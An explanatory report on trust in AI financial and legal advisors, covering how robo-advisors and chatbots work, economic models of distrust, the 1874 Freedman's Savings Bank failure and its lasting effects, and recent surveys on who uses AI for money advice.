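# Trust in AI financial and legal advisors across communities, and who gains

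## What are AI advisors, and what does it mean to trust one?

An AI advisor is software that gives a person individual guidance on money or law. The two widely used kinds are robo-advisors and chatbots. A robo-advisor recommends or manages an investment portfolio using a fixed algorithm. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a general-purpose program that answers questions in ordinary language, and people now ask it about their budgets, debts, leases and lawsuits. Robo-advisors have existed since the mid-2000s, and about 8% of Americans use one, according to Carman and Cook's *Trust in Financial Services* (2026), a working paper from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets. People began using chatbots for advice later, but in larger numbers. More than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money, according to OpenAI's own announcement,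 *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). Trust in these programs differs by race, gender, age and income, and that may affect who gains from them.

### How a robo-advisor works

*Robo advisors and access to wealth management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) describes how Wealthfront, the largest standalone robo-advisor in the United States in 2015, assigns portfolios to clients. A new client fills in an online questionnaire about age, income, savings and reactions to hypothetical investment decisions. The software turns the answers into a risk score from 0.5 to 10, in steps of 0.5. Each score corresponds to one portfolio, which divides the client's money among ten exchange-traded funds (baskets of assets that trade like a single share). The funds track stock and bond markets, real estate and commodities. Older and less wealthy clients get more bonds and fewer stocks.

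From then on, the software does the trading without any decisions from the client. If a good year for stocks pushes their portion of the portfolio above its intended weight, the software sells some and buys other funds to restore the intended weights, which is called rebalancing. Two clients with the same profile and the same attitude to risk hold the same portfolio.

Other services vary this method, and some let clients speak to a person by phone, but all of them work only from the information they collect. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on robo-advisers warns that some collect rather little, and suggests checking whether the questionnaire covers credit-card debt and student loans. A service that never asks about debt cannot take it into account, even though someone who pays 20% interest on a card will usually do better to clear the balance than to buy any portfolio.

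### How a chatbot differs

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text, and composes a new answer to whatever the user types instead of relying on a set questionnaire and a list of portfolios. The answer depends on how the user words the question and what else they mention. In a demonstration in OpenAI's announcement, ChatGPT was asked for help with saving a little more and first gave general tips, such as cancelling subscriptions and moving money on payday. Asked the same thing with access to a user's bank records, it proposed a monthly cap of $450 on dining and an automatic transfer of $500 into savings.

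Since May 2026, paying ChatGPT users in the United States have been able to link their financial accounts, so that ChatGPT can read their balances, transactions, investments and debts. It cannot change anything in the accounts, so users still have to carry out any advice themselves. Feng, Li and Liu (2025), in *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation*, distinguish "analytical" AI, which calculates portfolios and risks, from "generative" AI, which converses and explains. They expect advisory services to combine the two. Some robo-advisors already have a chat window, so robo-advisors and chatbots will probably become harder to tell apart.

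OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals to test its own default model for linked accounts, which scored 79 out of 100 on difficult personal finance tasks. In *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*, published by the US broadcaster NPR, Bisaha (2026) consulted experts who thought that chatbots can get the fundamentals right but may struggle with nuanced questions.

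### What they cost, and who owes the client a duty

At the time of Reher and Sokolinski's study, Wealthfront charged nothing on accounts under $10,000 and 0.25% a year on larger ones, or $25 per $10,000. Human advice costs far more. Feng and colleagues cite research on Canadian households whose advised portfolios carried expenses of about 2.5% a year, or $250 per $10,000. That was roughly 1.5 percentage points more than the expenses of comparable lifecycle funds, which shift from stocks to bonds as the saver ages.

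Chatbot subscriptions have a flat price, so they take a larger share of a smaller saver's money. ChatGPT's subscriptions cost $20 or $100 a month in May 2026, as Hall reported for the technology site 9to5Mac, and since June the cheaper one has included the linked accounts. That plan costs $240 a year, which is 2.4% of $10,000 in savings, close to the price of the Canadian advisors, but only 0.24% of $100,000. The comparison is a little unfair, since the subscription covers much more than financial guidance and anyone can ask the free version about money.

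Robo-advisors and general-purpose chatbots differ more in their legal duties than in price. In the United States, robo-advisors must follow the same securities laws as other investment advisers, including the fiduciary duty to act in the client's best interest, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC provides robo-adviser guidance* (2017). ChatGPT has no such duty, as the technology news site The Next Web pointed out when ChatGPT's finance feature appeared, and OpenAI describes the feature as "not a replacement for professional financial advice". In Britain, more than a quarter of consumers trust AI for financial advice, although it gives them none of the protections that come with a licensed adviser, according to PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026), which drew on findings from the country's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority. Similarly, a lawyer owes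 duties to a client that a general-purpose chatbot does not.

Cohen (2026), in *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT*, reports that the president of Osaic, a firm built on human advice, sees "no way" to hand bank details to an "unregulated AI tool". Osaic competes with such tools, so it has an interest in discouraging their use. A fiduciary duty does not guarantee impartial advice either. Feng and colleagues note that robo-advisors often favour funds that their parent company issues, and that some business models reward steering clients in ways the clients cannot see.

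### Trust, uptake and reliance

Trust is the belief that an advisor is competent and will not cheat or mistreat you. Uptake is the share of a group that starts to use an advisor. Reliance is how far users act on the advice they get. People often treat the three as one thing, but each can occur with little or none of the others.

A person can trust an advisor without using it. Until July 2015, Wealthfront required at least $5,000 to open an account, so someone with $3,000 could have trusted the company completely and still been unable to join. Reher and Sokolinski calculate that 37% of American retail investors could not have met the minimum without borrowing.

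The same company's records show uptake without reliance. Wealthfront offered a free online tool that examined a person's existing investments and displayed the portfolio Wealthfront would have chosen instead. In the sample of the tool's users that Reher and Sokolinski studied, 45% never became clients. They had used an AI advisor but left their money where it was. The records don't show whether distrust was the reason.

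Relying on an AI advisor involves using it, but does not require trusting it. A tenant with an eviction hearing the next morning and no lawyer may doubt every line a chatbot has drafted and file the document anyway, because the alternative is to file nothing.

The two kinds of advisor also differ in how closely uptake and reliance are linked. Once a client has moved money to a robo-advisor such as Wealthfront, the software makes the investment decisions, so the client relies on it by default. A chatbot user decides whether to act on each answer. Answers to a survey question such as "Have you used AI for financial advice?" are therefore much less informative about the behaviour of chatbot users than about that of robo-advisor clients.

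It also matters whom or what a person trusts. Institutional distrust is distrust of a class of organisations, such as banks or courts, and a person who feels it may still trust a cousin who works at a bank. Economists have argued that people hire financial advisors largely because a familiar, trusted person makes risk easier to bear. Trust in a machine is different again. Some people are reluctant to follow an algorithm even when its advice is as good as a human's, a tendency that researchers call algorithm aversion. But using an AI advisor also means dealing with the company that writes the code, holds the data and sets the fees. A client who likes the idea of a program without prejudice or sales targets may still distrust a robo-advisor because a bank owns it.

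### How much distrust keeps a person out of the market

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2008), in *Trusting the Stock Market*, show how distrust affects investors' choices. They compare buying stocks to a three-card game on the street. A passer-by can watch many rounds, form a good idea of the odds and still refuse to play, because the dealer may be a cheat.

In their model an investor believes that with some probability p the money will simply vanish, because the company is a scam or the broker runs off with it. With probability 1 − p the stocks pay their normal return. Returns here are gross, so that 1.08 means $100 becomes $108. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average result, buys stocks only if

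(1 − p) × expected gross return on stocks > safe gross return.

Rearranging gives the highest p at which buying still makes sense:

p < (expected gross return on stocks − safe gross return) ÷ expected gross return on stocks.

Suppose stocks return $1.08 per dollar invested and a savings account returns $1.03. If being cheated means losing everything, stocks have the higher expected return only when the chance of being cheated is below 0.05 ÷ 1.08, or about 4.6%. Someone who puts that chance at 4% expects 0.96 × $1.08 = $1.037 from stocks and buys them, while someone who puts it at 5% expects $1.026 and is better off with the savings account. With the American post-war averages that Guiso and colleagues used, $1.12 and $1.05, the limit is 6.25%.

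The condition does not depend on wealth, so it can explain why some rich people own no stocks. It also holds for cautious people, as long as getting started costs nothing, because the first dollar in stocks adds almost nothing to a person's total risk. Caution then affects how much people buy, while distrust can keep them from buying any.

Starting to invest usually takes money, or at least time and effort, so wealth matters. When Guiso and colleagues added a small fixed cost of entry, the highest perceived chance of being cheated at which people would still invest fell from 6.25% to 3%. A perceived 1% chance doubled the wealth a person needed before investing was worthwhile, and a 2% chance raised it almost fivefold. So a suspicion that would make a rich household buy fewer stocks can keep a household with modest savings from buying any.

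The model makes the harsh assumption that a cheated client loses everything. If the cheat takes only half, the limit in the 1.08 example rises to about 9.3%. The model also covers only part of what trust means. A client who thinks an advisor is honest but inept has no reason to raise p, but will expect a lower return, which can reverse the same inequality.

Real investors behave roughly as the model predicts. In a Dutch household survey, Guiso and colleagues found that people who thought others were trustworthy were more likely to buy stocks, by an amount equal to half the average rate. This held after they accounted for differences in risk aversion and optimism. They also studied trust in a particular institution, using data from customers of a large Italian bank. Customers with more confidence in the bank as a broker were also more likely to own stocks.

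### General trust and different kinds of investing

Carman and Cook revisited the question with more recent data from 6,047 Americans in a survey panel recruited by invitation. Like Guiso and colleagues, they asked whether "most people can be trusted" or one "can't be too careful", and about 37% chose the first answer. The table gives the share of each group that holds a product or uses a service, adjusted for age, sex, race, education, income, wealth and family situation.

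| Product or service | Not trusting | Trusting | Significant at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any investment account | 81% | 85% | yes |
| Retirement account | 68% | 74% | yes |
| Mutual funds | 43% | 51% | yes |
| Individual stocks | 44% | 48% | no |
| Cryptocurrency | 7% | 7% | no |
| Precious metals | 6% | 4% | yes |
| Financial professional | 21% | 29% | yes |
| Robo-advisor | 7% | 9% | no |

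The gap is widest where investors hand decisions to somebody else, as with mutual funds and human advisors. It disappears for cryptocurrency and reverses for gold and silver, which Carman and Cook think may attract people who distrust financial markets. They found no significant difference for robo-advisors, but this is weak evidence that there is none, because the estimate is higher for trusting people, few respondents use the service, and only those who already had an investment account were asked about it. Still, around 7% of people who are wary of others in general use a robo-advisor.

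In the appendix, Black respondents were 11.5 percentage points less likely than otherwise similar white respondents to say that most people can be trusted, and Hispanic respondents were about 10 points less likely. Both groups were also less likely to use a financial professional for investing, but more likely to use a robo-advisor. The regression implies that Black respondents used one at roughly twice the rate of similar white respondents. Low trust in people in general evidently does not rule out using an automated service. The survey did not measure trust in the service itself, so its results cannot show whether these users trust the algorithm more than they trust a human, or simply found it cheaper and easier to get.

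### How to read the studies

Most of the evidence on AI advisors comes from surveys, randomised experiments and difference-in-differences studies. Carman and Cook's survey shows that trusting people own more mutual funds, but not that trust is the cause. People who have had good fortune may both trust more and own more, and statistical adjustment removes only the differences that somebody measured. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by assigning people to groups by chance, so that the groups otherwise differ only by luck. Guiso and colleagues ran a small one inside their survey, showing a random half of respondents the two answers to the trust question in reverse order. The average answers barely changed, so the order had not biased them. When researchers can't randomise, they can sometimes use a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change over time in a group affected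 by some event with the change in a similar group that was not affected. For example, in July 2015 Wealthfront cut its minimum account from $5,000 to $500, which mattered to middle-class savers and hardly at all to wealthier ones. Suppose sign-ups rose by ten among the middle class and by four among the wealthy. The estimated effect of the cut is the difference, six, assuming that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers look for support for this assumption by checking whether the groups moved in parallel beforehand, as Reher and Sokolinski did. The estimate will be wrong if the wealthier group had its own reason to sign up that summer.

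## Why do some communities distrust banks and financial advisors?

In Guiso and colleagues' model, investors start with some suspicion that they will be cheated. People get that suspicion from their own experience, from family and neighbours, and from how banks treat them now. Economists have closely studied one such experience, the 1874 failure of the Freedman's Savings Bank, which cost tens of thousands of formerly enslaved Americans much of their savings. The bank had branches in some Southern counties but not others, so researchers can compare places that lived through the failure with places that did not.

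### The Freedman's Savings Bank

Congress chartered the Freedman's Savings Bank on 3 March 1865, in the last weeks of the Civil War, to give Black soldiers and newly freed people somewhere to save. Its founders were white churchmen, businessmen and abolitionists, and it had no Black directors at the start. Customers could open an account with five cents. Over the next seven years, the bank opened 37 branches in 17 states and Washington, D.C., and took deposits from about 100,000 people. About one in eight Black Southerners lived in a family with an account, according to *Financial Inclusion, Human Capital, and Wealth Accumulation* (Stein and Yannelis, 2020).

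Célérier and Tak (2023), in *Finance, Advertising and Fraud*, explain how the Freedman's Savings Bank won so much trust so quickly. They transcribed more than 3,200 newspaper articles and advertisements about some 130 banks, and found that no other bank advertised as much or made as many false promises. An 1865 circular presented the bank as a national institution, as safe as the government could make it. In 1871 a Louisiana newspaper told readers that the United States was responsible for every dollar deposited. Congress had chartered the bank but had not guaranteed its deposits. Many depositors took it for a branch of the Freedmen's Bureau, the federal agency that helped freed people, because John Alvord, the bank's founder and recruiter of customers, also worked for the Bureau.

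The charter required the bank to put two-thirds of its deposits into government securities but set few rules for the rest. In 1867 a new finance committee, whose leading member was the Washington financier Henry Cooke, began to lend depositors' money in breach of the charter. The committee lobbied Congress for permission, and in May 1870 Congress allowed loans backed by real estate worth at least twice the sum lent, but the committee broke that rule too. Célérier and Tak examined the 1,797 loans still on the books when the bank failed and identified the borrowers for 60% of the money. About 92% of depositors were Black, but 80% of the money went to white borrowers, many of them politicians, building contractors and associates of the committee. Borrowers had repaid only 5% of what had fallen due. After the 1870 change, the use of promises and moral appeals in the bank's advertising, such as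 telling readers to give up drink and save the money, rose by more than 25% relative to other banks.

Célérier and Tak date the bank's insolvency to 1872. A federal audit in January 1873 and a national financial panic that September alarmed depositors. Traweek and Wardlaw (2018), in *Societal Inequality and Bank Deposit Dynamics*, found that white depositors were twice as likely as Black depositors to close their accounts before the failure, which left Black depositors with more of the losses. Somebody may have tipped off the white depositors, but they also had longer experience with banks and may have recognized a run. In March 1874 the bank made Frederick Douglass, the most famous Black American of the time, its president to restore confidence. The trustees voted to close it on 29 June, according to UChicago News' *Why a 19th-century bank failure still matters*. A congressional committee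 wanted Cooke and three others put on trial, but nobody was held responsible.

### How much the depositors lost

Writers often say that the failure of the Freedman's Savings Bank destroyed half of Black wealth, while Célérier and Tak's figure is about 10%. The two numbers probably measure different things.

Célérier and Tak reached 10% by dividing the $2.8 million the bank owed its depositors by the total wealth of all Black people who lived within 50 miles of a branch, which they estimate from the 1870 census at $29 million. Most of those people had no account. Subtracting repayments brings the loss down to about 8%. The figure of one half comes from Mehrsa Baradaran's history of Black banking, *The Color of Money* (2017). In *Traumatic Financial Experiences and Persistent Changes in Financial Behavior* (2024), Arthi, Richardson and Van Orden think it likely refers to the losses of individual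 depositors. That is plausible, because the bank owed its 60,000 or so remaining depositors about $47 each, and more than 90% of the depositors whom Célérier and Tak found in the census had less than $100 in recorded wealth. A family with an account could therefore have lost half its wealth even if the total loss was only a tenth of the wealth of the Black population nearby.

Over nine years, the officials who wound up the bank declared payments of 62% of what it owed, but Célérier and Tak put the average recovery at 19.8%. They discount later payments at 6% a year, the interest rate the bank had promised, and they count the people who never collected. Delay explains only part of the difference, because even if the entire 62% had arrived with the last instalment, nine years after the failure, it would have been worth about 37% in 1874 money. The rest must come from depositors who received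 little or nothing. Fewer than half got the first payment, which was the largest. To claim, depositors had to send their deposit books to Washington and prove who they were, after being deceived by an institution with its headquarters there. Some sold their books instead, for around 8% of the deposit.

### Moving savings into life insurance

There are no surveys of what Black households thought of banks in the 1870s, so Arthi and colleagues looked for a change in what people did with their money, using life insurance as their measure. Before Social Security, American families of every income saved for old age through life insurance. Black families could buy it fairly easily because agents came to the door to sell policies and collect premiums. Arthi and colleagues used the occupations recorded in the census to count the insurance agents in each county from 1850 to 1940. An agent could visit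 only so many homes, so more agents meant more policies.

Their difference-in-differences study compared the change in agents per 1,000 households after 1874 in Southern counties that had ever had a branch with the change in Southern counties that never had one. Branch counties gained more agents, and the gap was still there in 1940, nearly 70 years after the failure. The size of the gap depends on how one makes the comparison.

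| Comparison by Arthi and colleagues | Extra agents per 1,000 households |
|---|---|
| Branch counties against all other Southern counties | 4.0 |
| The same, allowing for trends linked to Black residents' wealth, literacy, work and similar traits in 1870 | 1.6 |
| Other counties weighted to resemble branch counties in those traits | 1.8 |
| Other counties weighted to match the earlier path of agent numbers in branch counties | 2.6 |
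| Using only the part of branch location that postings of Black troops predict | 5.2 |

The simplest comparison probably overstates the effect, because the bank chose promising towns for its later branches, and insurance would have grown there anyway. Arthi and colleagues prefer the estimate of 1.8. When they compared only urban counties, they got between 0.8 and 2.4. Industry figures from the 1930s suggest that one more agent per 1,000 households meant new policies worth about $600 per household in today's money, so even the lower estimates are substantial.

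It is hard to check whether the two groups of counties were following parallel trends before 1874. Most Black Southerners were enslaved in 1850 and 1860 and could not buy insurance, so only the 1870 census shows their situation between emancipation and the failure. Dropping the two earlier censuses hardly changed the result, but it left only one census from before the failure, which is not enough to measure a trend.

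Arthi and colleagues ruled out some other explanations for the shift to insurance after the Freedman's Savings Bank failed. Counties where other banks lost unusually large amounts of deposits in the panic of 1873 also gained insurance agents, but the gain was about half as large, and the number of Black agents did not rise significantly. The loss of local banks does not explain the shift either, since the number of bank tellers did not fall in counties with Freedman's branches. Black agents, who sold only to Black customers, made up 13% to 20% of the additional agents. The Black share of the new demand was probably higher, because white agents also sold to Black households.

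Counties where a larger proportion of Black households had held accounts did not gain significantly more agents than other branch counties, which does not fit well with the idea that lost savings drove the change. News of the failure may have mattered more than personal loss, since everyone in a town would have heard about it. Branch counties may also have differed from counties without branches in some way the census does not record.

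The best evidence that people's beliefs had changed, and not just the places they lived in, comes from migrants. Arthi and colleagues used linked census records to follow Black Southerners who moved to Northern and Western states that had never had a branch. Where more of these migrants came from branch counties, there were more insurance agents. This held in a comparison with other Black migrants from the South, who had much in common with them. Their relatives who had never lived in a branch county had a similar effect. Migrants who became clergy, teachers or lawyers had two to three times the effect of those who worked as barbers, bartenders or in similar jobs, which suggests that respected people passed the warning on.

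But these effects are small. A typical destination had about seven more agents per 100,000 households because of migrants from branch counties. Migrants also chose where to go, and there is no record of Black migrants in these places from before the failure to compare them with. Arthi and colleagues tried to correct for this by predicting destinations from earlier migration routes, and the effect remained.

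### Who ran the bank

The failure raised demand for insurance less where Black customers had access to a Black-owned bank. In branch counties where no Black-owned bank ever opened, the number of insurance agents rose by about 1.6 per 1,000 households more than in similar counties without a branch. Where one did open, the difference almost disappeared. Black tellers also weakened the effect. Arthi and colleagues conclude that trust within the community made up for some of the distrust of banks. The estimate for Black-owned banks is imprecise, though, and the cause could run the other way, since founders may have opened them where people were already willing to use a bank again. Black-owned banks struggled to attract depositors for decades after 1874.

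Célérier and Tak compared the Freedman's Savings Bank with two New York savings banks for immigrants, one Irish and one German, whose directors shared their depositors' background. The immigrant banks advertised much as ordinary banks did, without the false promises and sermons found in the Freedman's bank's advertising. Two banks are a small sample, but the comparison suggests that having managers from another group made it easier to mislead depositors.

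None of this research measures attitudes to AI. Distrust of banks also did not spread evenly to other financial companies. Most Black households bought their insurance from white-owned firms, which supplied 84% of the insurance held by Black residents in one mid-century study of Baltimore. Black families had long experience of burial insurance through churches and mutual aid societies, so insurance was more familiar to them than banking. Nor does distrust of banks necessarily make people cautious about other financial products. Célérier and Tak cite reporting by *The Economist* in 2022 that Black Americans were more likely than others to invest in cryptocurrency and to believe that the government regulated it, a belief that resembles the false guarantee of the 1870s.

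### Why a first failure can weigh so much

The same news of a bank failure changes some people's minds far more than others'. Arthi and colleagues explain this with a model of learning that other researchers had applied to the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which government doctors deceived Black men for decades. After the press exposed the study, Black men lost more trust in doctors than Black women did. Women had more experience with doctors because they saw them when they had children, so the news changed their views less.

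The arithmetic is simple. Let p be a person's estimate of the chance that a bank will lose its customers' money, and let n be the number of banks whose record that estimate is worth. After one failure the estimate becomes

(n × p + 1) ÷ (n + 1).

Suppose two people both estimate the risk at 2%. An experienced customer's estimate is based on the equivalent of 50 banks, so one failure raises it to 3.9%. A newcomer's estimate is a vague impression worth two banks, so the same failure raises it to about 35%. The newcomer would then have to see about 20 sound banks in a row before the estimate fell below 4.6%, the limit for buying stocks in the example based on Guiso and colleagues' model. A newcomer who keeps the money at home doesn't see any sound banks, so the estimate stays high.

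People new to banking can have good reason to distrust banks. The Freedman's Savings Bank was the first bank that most Black Americans had known. Arthi and colleagues calculate that newly freed people would have concluded from personal experience that banking crises happened twice as often as the wider public had experienced, and were much more painful for depositors. They could have reached that conclusion without thinking that race had anything to do with it.

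By itself, the model predicts that people become less wary as they get to know more banks, so for the effect to last until 1940, older people must have passed their estimates on. In 1913 the Black bank president Richard Henry Boyd complained that elders who remembered the failure still taught children to distrust banks. The model also leaves out what depositors thought the failure meant. They may have concluded that banks are risky, or that banks run by white people would cheat Black customers. The weaker effect near Black-owned banks suggests that at least some drew the second conclusion.

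### Distrust near the old branches today

Stein and Yannelis looked for lasting effects of the failure in a national survey by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits. According to UChicago News, they used 2017 answers from people without a bank account. Black respondents in counties that once had a branch were more likely than Black respondents elsewhere to cite mistrust of financial institutions as a reason for having no account. White respondents showed no such pattern, which makes it less likely that banks in those counties are simply worse for everyone.

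In an interview with Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, Yannelis said that Black Americans who live near a former branch are significantly less likely to say they trust financial institutions. The published result is narrower, because it compares only the reasons that people without an account give for not having one. It is also a correlation in an appendix table, and Stein and Yannelis call for more work to establish how far the failure explains today's gaps.

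Stein and Yannelis's main finding, that the bank helped its customers before it failed, is in serious dispute. They found that account holders were more likely to go to school, read, work and own property in 1870. Célérier and Tak repeated the exercise and concluded that 95% of the people counted as depositors were not depositors, because the method matched names too loosely. When they compared people who had opened accounts before 1870 with those who opened them afterward, they found no benefit. The matching problem does not affect the finding on mistrust, which uses only a list of counties and a modern survey. But Célérier and Tak also object that the bank opened its branches where Black residents already had better access to wages and schools. This objection also applies to the mistrust finding, because those counties may differ today for reasons unrelated to the failure.

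Many Black families also left the South in the century after 1874, so a county's current residents may have no connection with its old branch. The comparison would therefore tend to hide a real effect. But the failure was one of many harms, and according to Chicago Booth's account, slavery, segregation and redlining (denying mortgages to Black neighbourhoods) together probably far outweigh any effect of one bank. The historian Justene Hill Edwards (2025) lists redlining alongside the subprime lending of the early 2000s as evidence that American banks have repeatedly preyed on people with little power to fight back. Many people who took out subprime mortgages are still alive, and their distrust of lenders can come from their own experience rather than family stories.

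### Money, fees and present treatment

History can't be the only reason some households do without banks, because the number who do so has changed too fast. In 2023 about 4.2% of American households, or 5.6 million, had no account, the lowest rate on record and roughly half the rate of 2011, according to Fortune's *More Americans than ever have bank accounts* (2024). Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal news site, notes that the rate also fell by about half among minority households, although it remained well above the 1.9% rate among white households. The events of the 1870s can't explain this decline, so something more recent, such as higher incomes, cheaper accounts or easier access, must have brought millions of households into banking.

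The share of households without a bank account can fall in every group while the gap between groups persists, so inherited distrust may still explain part of that gap. The gap was large in the 2015 survey, when 18.2% of Black households had no account, compared with 3.1% of white households. Stein and Yannelis report that almost a third of households without an account cited a lack of trust in banks, and that Black households did so more often than others.

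The survey's questions limit how much one can read into the answers. The FDIC (2024) drafted a version for 2025 that asks households without an account whether any of six things keep them from opening one:

- problems with past banking or credit history
- lack of the necessary identification
- not enough money to maintain an account
- inconvenient branch hours or locations
- a wish to keep finances private
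- distrust of banks

People can choose several reasons, and their answers may be related. A customer who ran short of money, paid repeated overdraft fees and closed the account could truthfully choose three. The draft has no separate item for fees, so some people who left because of fees will probably appear under lack of money and others under distrust.

Trevon Logan, an economist at Ohio State University, thinks lack of money is the main obstacle to having a bank account. In Chicago Booth's *How Powerful Is Financial Inclusion* he says that people without accounts "lack the resources" to have one. A $10 monthly fee takes 40% of a $300 balance over a year, but 2.4% of a $5,000 balance. A household that spends everything it earns by the end of the month also can't keep a $500 minimum balance. Such a household might be better off without an account even if it trusted its bank completely.

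Low balances and discrimination are hard to separate from history, which helped produce them. Families that lost their savings in 1874, or could not get a mortgage in 1940, had less to pass on. Célérier and Tak also cite a large body of research that found racial differences in mortgage approvals, borrowing costs and the quality of financial services in recent decades. A Black customer who expects worse treatment from a bank may therefore be right, and reassurance about the past would not be a good reason to change that expectation.

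Human financial advisors have another reason to overlook people with modest savings. An advisor who charges 1% a year earns $100 from a client with $10,000 and $10,000 from a client with $1 million, and the second client doesn't need a hundred times as much work. Advisors will therefore look for wealthy clients, and because white households have more wealth on average, Black and Hispanic households will hear from advisors less often. People who have never had an advisor also have little experience to weigh against a bad story about one.

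Wealth does not fully explain the racial gap that Carman and Cook found in the use of financial professionals, since the gap remained among people with similar incomes and wealth. Distrust could explain the remaining gap, but so could advisors' choices about where to open offices and whom to call, which the survey did not measure. A question about trusting people in general also does not show whether someone has avoided advisors or has never met one.

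## Who says they trust AI with money, and who uses it?

If distrust of banks carried over to AI advisors, Black Americans and others with reason to distrust banks would be less interested in AI advice than everyone else. Surveys from 2024 to 2026 make it possible to check this, but their estimates of how many people ask AI about money range from 7% to 66%, so it helps to understand why they differ before comparing groups.

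### Why the polls disagree

The most detailed survey is by the polling company Gallup, which questioned 5,075 American adults aged 21 and over online between 20 March and 6 April 2026. Kemp reports in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance* that three-quarters of them had sought financial guidance in the past year, and that 18% of those, or 13% to 14% of all adults, had asked an AI tool such as ChatGPT or Claude. The Financial Health Network, an American nonprofit that studies household finances, found a lower figure a year earlier. Walster and Waters report in *The Early Adopters* that the share of people in its survey who had used a chatbot for financial advice rose from 3% in 2024 to 7% in 2025.

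Some businesses have published much higher numbers. The table adds results from the market-research firm J.D. Power (2025), the polling company YouGov, the lender Credit One Bank (2026) and the financial technology company SAVVI Financial. *US workers want human review of AI financial advice* (Bacudo, 2026) covers the SAVVI survey.

| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
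| Walster and Waters | US consumers, 2025 | Has used a chatbot for financial advice | 7% |
| J.D. Power, September 2025 | US consumers | Uses AI tools or chatbots for financial information | 14% |
| YouGov | 854 investors without a current advisor, June 2026 | Uses AI to learn about investments | 14% |
| Kemp | Adults who sought guidance in the past year, spring 2026 | Asked an AI tool | 18% |
| Credit One Bank | US consumers, 2026 | Asked an AI app or chatbot for financial advice in the past year | 26% |
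| J.D. Power, July 2025 | US consumers | Has used an AI tool for financial advice or information | 51% |
| Bacudo | Over 600 full-time employees aged 25 to 60, 2026 | Has used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial guidance | 57% |
| Credit Karma, cited by Walster and Waters | People who have used generative AI | Has used it to seek financial advice | 66% |

The surveys differ partly because they sampled different people. Credit Karma, a personal finance company, got its 66% from people who had already used generative AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% used chatbots for any purpose in February 2026. Applying Credit Karma's 66% to that 49% gives about a third of all adults. SAVVI surveyed only people with full-time jobs, which leaves out retirees, the people least likely to use AI.

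Question wording matters at least as much. J.D. Power's two results are only two months apart, but the July figure counted anyone who had ever used an AI tool for advice or information, while the September one came from a question about where people get financial information. Some July respondents may have been counting the AI summaries that search engines now show above their results, which 60% of Americans read, according to Gottfried and colleagues. If everyone in the July figure had meant chatbots, more Americans would have been asking chatbots about money in July 2025 than were using them for any purpose seven months later.

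How pollsters recruit people probably affects the results too. Gallup's American respondents come from a probability panel, whose members it selects at random and invites, while anyone can sign up for an opt-in panel. People who volunteer for online surveys are likely to be keener on technology than others, and adjusting the results for age or education won't fully correct for that. Gallup also surveyed 2,117 Canadians, but their panel was not a random sample, so its comparisons between the two countries are rough.

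Most of these organisations also have something to sell. Gallup's partner was Edward Jones, which sells advice from human advisors. On its web page *Only 16% of Americans say their finances truly support the life*, Edward Jones says that "fulfilled" adults are 4.3 times likelier than stressed ones to work with a financial advisor, and then invites readers to find one. The ratio is correct, but people whose finances are in order can afford advisors more easily, and Kemp warns against concluding that the advisor made the difference. A sponsor can shape a survey through its choice of questions and headlines even when every number is right.

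### Trusting AI and using it

Kemp reports that 3% of American adults had a great deal of confidence in AI's expertise in managing money, and about 30% had at least some. For human financial advisors, the figures were about 25% and 79%. The Financial Health Network found that 12% trusted chatbots for financial advice and 43% distrusted them. Trust was about the same for social media (11%) and much higher for friends or family (58%) and financial professionals (57%). J.D. Power, however, concluded that consumers "generally trust" the information they get from AI tools.

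The same person could give all of these answers. Someone who thinks ChatGPT can explain an index fund correctly may have "some" confidence in its expertise but not trust it to say where their savings should go. Expertise is only one part of trust. The Financial Health Network's question is closer to the choice people face when acting on advice, so 12% is probably the better estimate of how many would trust a chatbot with a real decision.

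Trust also depends on the task. In September and October 2025, researchers at the University of Chicago put questions to 4,073 adults for Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026). One was "how much would you trust financial companies to use AI responsibly" in each of nine services. The share who trusted them completely or somewhat was:

- 58% for monitoring a bank account
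- 48% for budgeting or tracking spending
- 35% for rebalancing an investment portfolio
- 25% for buying, trading or storing cryptocurrency

People seem more comfortable with AI monitoring their money than moving it. But the rebalancing question described changes "based on current events", which sounds riskier than a robo-advisor's routine rebalancing, so the answers may understate trust in ordinary robo-advisors. Only 7% of respondents thought they had encountered AI investment advice from a financial company. Of those, 40% felt positive about the experience and 25% negative.

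Trust is a poor predictor of where people go for financial help. Although 79% of Americans have confidence in financial advisors, only 32% of those who sought guidance in Gallup's survey consulted one, while 73% did their own research online. Cost is one reason. In a survey by the personal finance website NerdWallet, 22% of people who had asked chatbots about money said it was cheaper than asking a human expert, and 12% said they had no access to one. Most users gave neither reason, so convenience and curiosity probably matter too.

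Low trust does not seem to stop people from relying on AI for ideas about money. EMARKETER's *Gen Z looks to AI and social media for financial ideas* cites a Wells Fargo survey in which two-thirds of people who had used AI this way had acted on its suggestions. Of those who acted, 90% called the ideas profitable or worthwhile. These are their own judgements, and acting on a suggestion could mean anything from cancelling a subscription to moving a pension.

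### Age and gender

The largest differences are between age groups. About a quarter of millennials and Gen Z adults (roughly, people under 45) who sought guidance had asked AI, compared with 16% of Gen X and 7% of baby boomers, according to *Some US adults are using AI for financial guidance* (Morga, 2026), a news report on the Gallup survey. Use of human advisors rose with age, from 14% of Gen Z to 21% of millennials and 55% of boomers, so Gen Z adults were more likely to consult AI than a professional. The pattern was similar in Canada, where about 30% of the two younger generations used AI and 65% of boomers used an advisor.

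The Financial Health Network's survey also found less use and trust among older people, but its figures were lower overall. In 2025, 14% of people aged 18 to 25 had used a chatbot for financial advice, compared with 1% of those aged 65 and over. Trust was between 15% and 18% among people under 50 and 3% among the oldest. Confidence peaked at a slightly older age in Gallup's survey, where 36% of millennials had at least some confidence in AI, compared with 32% of Gen Z and 15% of boomers.

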